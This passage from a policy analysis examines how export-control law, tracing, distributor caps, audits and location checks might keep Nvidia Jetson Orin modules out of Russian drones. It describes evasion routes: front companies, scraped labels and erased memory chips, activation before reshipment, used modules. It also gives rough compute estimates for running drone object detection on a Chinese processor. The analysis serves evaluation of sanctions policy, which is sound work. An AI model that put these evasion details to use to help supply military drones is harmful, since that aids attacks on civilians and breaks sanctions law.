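It is harder to judge whether a trader earlier in the chain has broken the law. If a shop in Shenzhen sells a hundred modules to another Chinese company in good faith, the sale remains legal even if the buyer ships them to Moscow the next day. If the shop prepared the Russian customs papers or agreed to describe the modules as something else, it would be part of the offence. US law also forbids people to help with a violation, or to finance, store or transport goods when they know that a violation involving those goods has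 occurred or is about to occur.

Used modules remain under US jurisdiction, so a hobbyist who sells a used Orin directly to a buyer in Russia needs a licence, just as a distributor would. If the modules in Russian weapons are second-hand, as Nvidia suggests, the company is probably not responsible for those sales, but selling them to Russia without a licence is still illegal.

The Russian importer has the weakest defence under US law but the least reason to worry about breaking it, because a Russian court is not going to convict a company for violating US export controls to supply the Russian army. In 2022 Russia also began allowing imports of listed foreign brands without the trademark owner's permission, a policy it calls parallel import.

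### Penalties

Wilfully breaking the EAR is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum civil penalty in 2025 was about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. An Orin Nano 8GB now lists at $399, so the maximum civil penalty for a single module is more than 900 times its price. BIS usually settles for much less than the maximum, especially if a company has reported its own mistake.

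BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports of US goods. For Nvidia or a large distributor, this would do far more damage than a fine. BIS can add foreign companies to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell them goods subject to the EAR, which BIS often refuses. The US Treasury can freeze a company's assets and threaten the foreign banks that serve it.

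These measures work best against people who have something to lose in the United States. American prosecutors can arrest a buyer in Brooklyn, but they can only indict a trader in Shenzhen, because China will not hand over its own citizens. A trader who travels little and is paid in yuan may be little affected. The owners of a shell company on the Entity List can replace it within days, but a firm with a brand and steady customers, such as a maker of carrier boards, would find it much harder to start again under a new name.

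### European law

The EU's main trade sanctions on Russia are in Council Regulation 833/2014. It bans selling, supplying or exporting many electronic goods, directly or indirectly, to anyone in Russia or for use there, whether or not the goods come from the EU. The ban covers the goods on the Common High Priority List.

Farnell's page gives the Orin NX 8GB's European classification as "NLR", or "no licence required". This refers to the EU's general controls on dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The sanctions on Russia still apply, but a reader could easily take "NLR" as permission to export the module anywhere, which is the same confusion that arises over the US rules.

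Since March 2024, Article 12g of the regulation has also required EU exporters that sell high-priority goods to buyers outside the EU to include a contract term forbidding re-export to Russia or for use in Russia. Sales to a group of partner countries, which includes the United States and Japan but not China or Türkiye, are exempt. The contract must contain adequate remedies for a breach, such as a financial penalty or the right to cancel, and the exporter must tell its national authorities if it learns of one.

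Suppose a German distributor sells Orin NX modules under customs code 8471.50 to a robotics supplier in Shenzhen, so the contract must contain the clause. If the supplier then sends the modules to St Petersburg, it has broken the contract and the distributor can demand the agreed penalty. The EU generally can't prosecute the supplier, because the regulation covers only people and companies from the EU and business done at least partly in the EU. The sale of a module under code 8473.30 might not require the clause, but a distributor who knowingly exported one to Russia through China would still be breaking the law.

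The clause binds only the first buyer. Under the European Commission's model wording, that buyer agrees to use its best efforts to stop later resellers from undermining the ban, but the EU exporter has no contract with those resellers, and a third or fourth buyer may have made no such promise. Since December 2024, a further provision has required sellers of high-priority goods to assess the risk that the goods will reach Russia, take steps to reduce it, and make their foreign subsidiaries do the same.

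The European test of knowledge resembles the American one. A company is not liable if it neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that it was breaching the sanctions. The ban on circumvention also covers anyone who is aware that a deal may circumvent the sanctions and accepts that possibility.

National authorities enforce these rules. A 2024 EU directive required member states to make serious breaches a crime, with maximum prison terms of at least five years for many offences involving €100,000 or more. States need not criminalise breaches worth less than €10,000, though the values of linked shipments are added together. At current list prices, €10,000 buys fewer than 30 Orin Nano 8GB modules, so a person who posted a small box of them might face only an administrative fine in some countries.

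### Chinese law

China regards the American and European measures as unilateral and does not enforce them. It accepts UN Security Council sanctions, but there are none on Russia over the war because Russia has a veto. A Chinese company that sends an Orin to Moscow with accurate customs papers therefore breaks US law but most likely not Chinese law.

China's own export controls cover certain drones and drone parts. Since September 2024, China has also barred exporters from knowingly sending civilian drones that are not on its control list abroad for military use. These rules do not obviously apply to an Orin, which is a general-purpose computer. If China wanted to stop the trade, it could add such computers to its control list without endorsing foreign sanctions.

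Chinese law can penalise a company for obeying foreign rules. Rules from January 2021 let the Ministry of Commerce order companies not to comply with a foreign law that it considers an unjustified restriction on Chinese trade. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed later that year, forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets those harmed sue.

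An authorised distributor in China that sells to a trader with obvious links to Russia therefore risks losing its contract with Nvidia and ending up on the Entity List. If it refuses and cites US sanctions, the trader might sue. The distributor can usually give a commercial reason for refusing instead, such as missing information about the end user. Many Chinese banks and manufacturers are cautious because they need dollars or American parts, but a small trader that needs neither has little reason to be.

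A European exporter might have trouble enforcing its contract clause for similar reasons. Because the clause is a private promise, a Chinese court could enforce it like any other term, but the court could also refuse on the ground that the clause carries out foreign sanctions. Exporters can reduce this risk by choosing arbitration outside mainland China, though if the buyer's only assets are in China, collecting an award would still depend on a Chinese court.

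## Whether tracing or tighter sales rules would keep the modules out

Tighter sales rules could make it slower and more expensive for Russia to get Jetson Orins, but they probably could not keep every module out. A drone programme needs very few modules compared with the civilian market, and most of the proposed checks work best on large orders.

### How many modules a programme needs

Nvidia does not publish how many Jetsons it sells. The nearest public figure is its August count of three million developers who had built on its robotics products. The table compares that number with three sizes of drone programme, using the current list price of $399 for an Orin Nano 8GB. The figure of 50 modules for a test programme is a guess.

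| Programme | Modules per year | Cost at list price | Share of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests like those over Zaporizhzhia | 50 | $20,000 | 0.0017% |
| Several thousand autonomous Molniyas | 5,000 | $2 million | 0.17% |
| As many Molniyas as Beskrestnov says Ukraine shoots down | 360,000 | $144 million | 12% |

The number of developers is only a rough guide to sales, since some developers never buy a Jetson and a robot maker may buy thousands. But even if Nvidia sold only 500,000 Jetsons a year, 5,000 would be 1% of them, and normal variation in orders could easily hide that.

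Putting an Orin in every Molniya would be much harder to hide, because somebody would have to order 30,000 modules a month. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle found $108 million in Nvidia products entering Russia in almost five years. A single year's supply of the modules would cost more than that, although Yle's total is a minimum. Sales rules might therefore prevent Russia from making every Molniya autonomous, even if they couldn't prevent it from building a few thousand autonomous ones.

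### Tracing a module to its first buyer

A Jetson module normally has a serial number on its label and in a small memory chip. Ukrainian investigators could read the number from a wreck and pass it to Nvidia or to BIS, the US export control agency. Nvidia would look up the distributor that received the module, and the distributor would look for the invoice. US rules require exporters to keep such records for five years, so the records for a module sold in 2025 should still exist.

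If a distributor did not record which serial number went to which customer, a trace would produce only a list of everyone who bought from the same batch. Comparing the lists from several wrecks would narrow the search. If one module came from a batch sold to 40 customers, and another from a different batch also sold to 40, the few names on both lists would be the ones to investigate.

This would take little more than staff time. Nvidia or the US government may already have traced some modules privately. Russian builders could prevent a trace by scraping off the label and erasing the memory chip, or by buying used modules. A trace may also end at a small trader in Shenzhen, where BIS has little power to enforce its rules.

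Tracing shows where the other measures should apply, although it does not stop a shipment itself. The result might also favour Nvidia. If three modules were traced to three students who had sold their kits online, the company's explanation about second-hand Jetsons would be much more credible than it is now.

### Checks and limits at distributors

TechRadar argues that closing the gap would probably require closer monitoring of resellers and distributors rather than restrictions on manufacturers. The two are hard to separate because the manufacturer writes the distributor's contract. Nvidia already uses its position this way with data-centre chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia could set a similar condition for Jetson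 distributors, such as recording the serial numbers and end user for every order above 50 modules.

A stricter proposal is to limit how many modules one customer may buy in a year, but a buyer could get around the limit by using several front companies. A US rule for advanced AI chips, which the government later abandoned, had this weakness. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, it would have let each firm in many countries receive up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence, with no limit for the country as a whole. If the same cap applied to Jetsons, three front companies could buy 5,100 modules, enough for several thousand drones.

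Under a cap of 50, a buyer who wanted 5,000 modules would need 100 front companies. That would take much more work, and each new company would be another chance for somebody to notice. It could still be possible, since Yle found more than 300 sellers of Nvidia products to Russia. The cap would also stop an honest firm that wanted to build 200 warehouse robots. It would be more sensible to allow large orders once the distributor has checked the buyer, and to combine orders from companies with the same owner or address when counting them.

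None of this would catch a test programme that bought its modules five at a time.

### Audits of board makers

Firms that build Nvidia's modules into their own computers, as Leetop did with the one in the V2U drone, could account for the modules they buy. Suppose such a firm bought 1,000 modules last year, has 100 in stock and can show that 700 went to named robot makers. An auditor would ask about the remaining 200. If those went to a trading company with no products of its own, the auditor would want to see that company's sales too.

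Some of the debate about inspecting data centres applies here. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the proposed US law allows periodic inspections, which give a dishonest owner time to move things, and calls for random visits or very short notice. Video inspections are cheaper, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that they are easier to stage, for instance using AI-generated video. For a board maker, false invoices are probably the greater danger, because an auditor can count the modules in stock but has to trust the paperwork for those already shipped.

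Audits would take a small firm several days and might drive away some customers who dislike the questions. Nvidia could make them a condition of supply. A board maker could still avoid them by buying from a reseller that is not under contract to Nvidia, though it would probably pay more and could not rely on steady deliveries. Audits are therefore a reasonable way to disrupt a large programme that depends on finished computers from one manufacturer.

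### Online activation and location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of "landmark" servers in known places that would send signals to AI chips in data centres. The chip's reply also has to prove its identity, so that another device can't answer for it (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back,

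maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that replies to a server in Hong Kong within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. Moscow is about 7,100 kilometres from Hong Kong, so a reply from there would take at least 47 milliseconds. Routing the connection through another country cannot shorten the delay. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because a poor connection can also delay it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

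Location verification suits data centres, where expensive chips stay connected for years. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes it as a technique for devices that can connect to a network. IAPS adds that it reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored. A module for a Molniya drone spends nearly all its time in shipment or in workshops, then flies once in an aircraft without an antenna.

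Nvidia could instead require each Jetson to connect once before it would work, but a trader could activate the modules in Shenzhen and post them to Russia. Requiring a module to check in every month to keep working would be a more serious obstacle, but it would also disable modules that farmers, miners and ship owners use where there is no connection. The check would have to be in protected start-up software, because buyers load their own software onto the module and could otherwise leave the check out. It would not affect modules already sold.

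Cost estimates for tracing come from work on data-centre chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but to have serious limitations. It recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. For Jetsons, that would mean a register of students' and hobbyists' addresses, which would be expensive to maintain and out of date within weeks.

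### What the bills in Congress would cover

The main US proposal for location checks, the Chip Security Act, would not cover the Orin. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced applies to products classified under ECCN 3A090 and 4A090, the entries for advanced AI chips and for computers that contain them. No Orin is powerful enough to count as an advanced AI chip.

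The bill would not disable smuggled chips either. *The Chip Security Act*, a document from the bill's supporters at CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". If the bill were extended to Jetsons, it would therefore produce reports of modules in the wrong country, but the modules would keep working.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. The House of Representatives had passed its version of the annual defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026)), and congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Jensen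 Huang (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026)). He had not signalled support for the measures before (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

The other two bills have even less to do with Jetsons. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which goes well beyond the Chip Security Act. Even a law requiring this might not cover an Orin made and sold in China, because the module would never leave the United States.

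The government would also need time to apply the new law. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be audits, inventories or location checks. If Congress kept that deadline and the president signed the bill in December, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

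The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member, reportedly disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia therefore can't object that tracking is always impossible, but it has much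 better reasons for not tracking Jetsons.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted their chips. This duty would be easy to extend to Jetsons. Nvidia would then have to tell the U.S. government what it had learned each time Ukraine found one in a Russian drone. This would cost little and would not burden ordinary buyers.

### Sanctions on resellers

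The United States or the EU has sanctioned about a quarter of the sellers Yle found, but most sellers made only one recorded shipment. Sanctioning a company after its only shipment does its owners little harm.

Sanctions are still useful where local law allows the sale. TechSpot describes an Indian pharmaceutical company that shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months, 998 of them with Nvidia H100 chips. The exports were legal under India's trade rules, so India could not prosecute. But a company with a real business can lose its bank or its suppliers if the United States sanctions it, and that threat may be enough to deter the sale.

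The threat of prosecution has apparently stopped at least one sale. After the scandal around Huang broke, Chinese intermediaries that supplied Russia with H100 and H200 chips ran short and tried to order from an independent US company. It refused for fear of criminal prosecution, according to the Gamers Nexus investigation that RBC-Ukraine summarises. This is good evidence that fear of punishment can delay a shipment, but a buyer of Jetsons would have less difficulty finding another seller because many more shops sell them.

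### Students, small firms and Ukraine

Strict rules would mostly burden students and small companies. The cost of checking a buyer is small next to a $200,000 order, but not next to the price of a single module. If every module required a licence, many shops would stop selling them, and students would have to wait weeks for a computer that Russia could still buy second-hand. This is a strong argument against licensing every sale, but a much weaker one against asking a company that orders 300 modules what it will do with them.

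Ukraine also has an interest in keeping the modules on open sale, because its own developers of autonomous drones need computers of the same class. No official count of the Jetsons in Ukrainian drones is public, but the demand for guidance computers in general is large. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

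An exemption would be easy to arrange for a large Ukrainian manufacturer, because the government can vouch for it. Small workshops would have more trouble. They may need a few dozen modules quickly, and a new company with a military purpose and no trading history might look much like a Russian front to a cautious distributor. A rule that delayed both armies by a month could hurt Ukraine more, because Ukraine generally tries to obey the rule.

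### Other processors

Russian drone builders have so far relied heavily on American processors, but this doesn't show that they could not use others.

A rough calculation suggests they could. Rockchip, a Chinese company, sells a processor called the RK3588 with a neural-network accelerator that it rates at 6 TOPS. The small version of the YOLOv8 object detector needs about 0.86 trillion operations per second to process 30 images per second. If the Rockchip accelerator reached a third of its peak, as the Orin Nano did in Nvidia's test of another network, it would have 2 trillion available:

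0.86 ÷ 2 = 43%.

The detector would fit, but it would leave much less capacity for visual navigation than on an Orin. The builders could also process only 10 images per second, which would take about 14% of the accelerator's practical capacity. A drone flying at 60 kilometres per hour would travel 1.7 metres between images, which is probably acceptable for finding something as large as a propane tank.

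This is only an estimate, and a real network may run better or worse on a different chip. The builders would also need time to convert and retest their software. Even a perfectly effective ban on Jetsons would therefore probably delay the autonomous Molniya or make it less capable, but would not end it. Russia is also trying to reduce its dependence on foreign parts. The responsibilities of a presidential commission set up in February 2026 include the electronic components that AI needs, though Bondar describes this as a goal Russia has not achieved.

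### What export controls have done so far

Controls have made electronics more expensive for Russia. The Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies found that Russian buyers paid about 87% more in 2024 than in 2021 for Chinese exports of goods under Western export controls, while buyers in other countries paid about 9% more. No comparable figures exist for Jetsons, but the same 87% increase on an Orin Nano 8GB would add about $350 to a drone that costs roughly $2,000 with the module. Russia would pay an extra $1.7 million for 5,000 drones, a tiny fraction of its defence budget.

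The effect on quantity is less clear, because Russia's official import figures are unreliable. Rikor, a Russian computer maker, says it bought roughly 30% more processors in 2024 than in 2023, according to TechSpot. One company's purchases don't represent the whole market, but they do show that a determined buyer could increase its supply despite the controls. Delays are harder to measure. Bondar followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some run by drone engineers, partly to see how developers cope with component shortages. Developers evidently do run short and look for workarounds.

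Sanctions on resellers would mostly raise the price, which alone is unlikely to save anyone in Zaporizhzhia. Location checks would do almost nothing to a drone that never goes online. Distributor checks and audits of board makers could do more if they kept Russia from buying the same module in large numbers, since builders who receive a mixture of computers have to adapt and test their software for each. Stopping most of the supply would require China to ban the exports and enforce the ban at its border, although travelers could still carry in a few dozen modules in their luggage.
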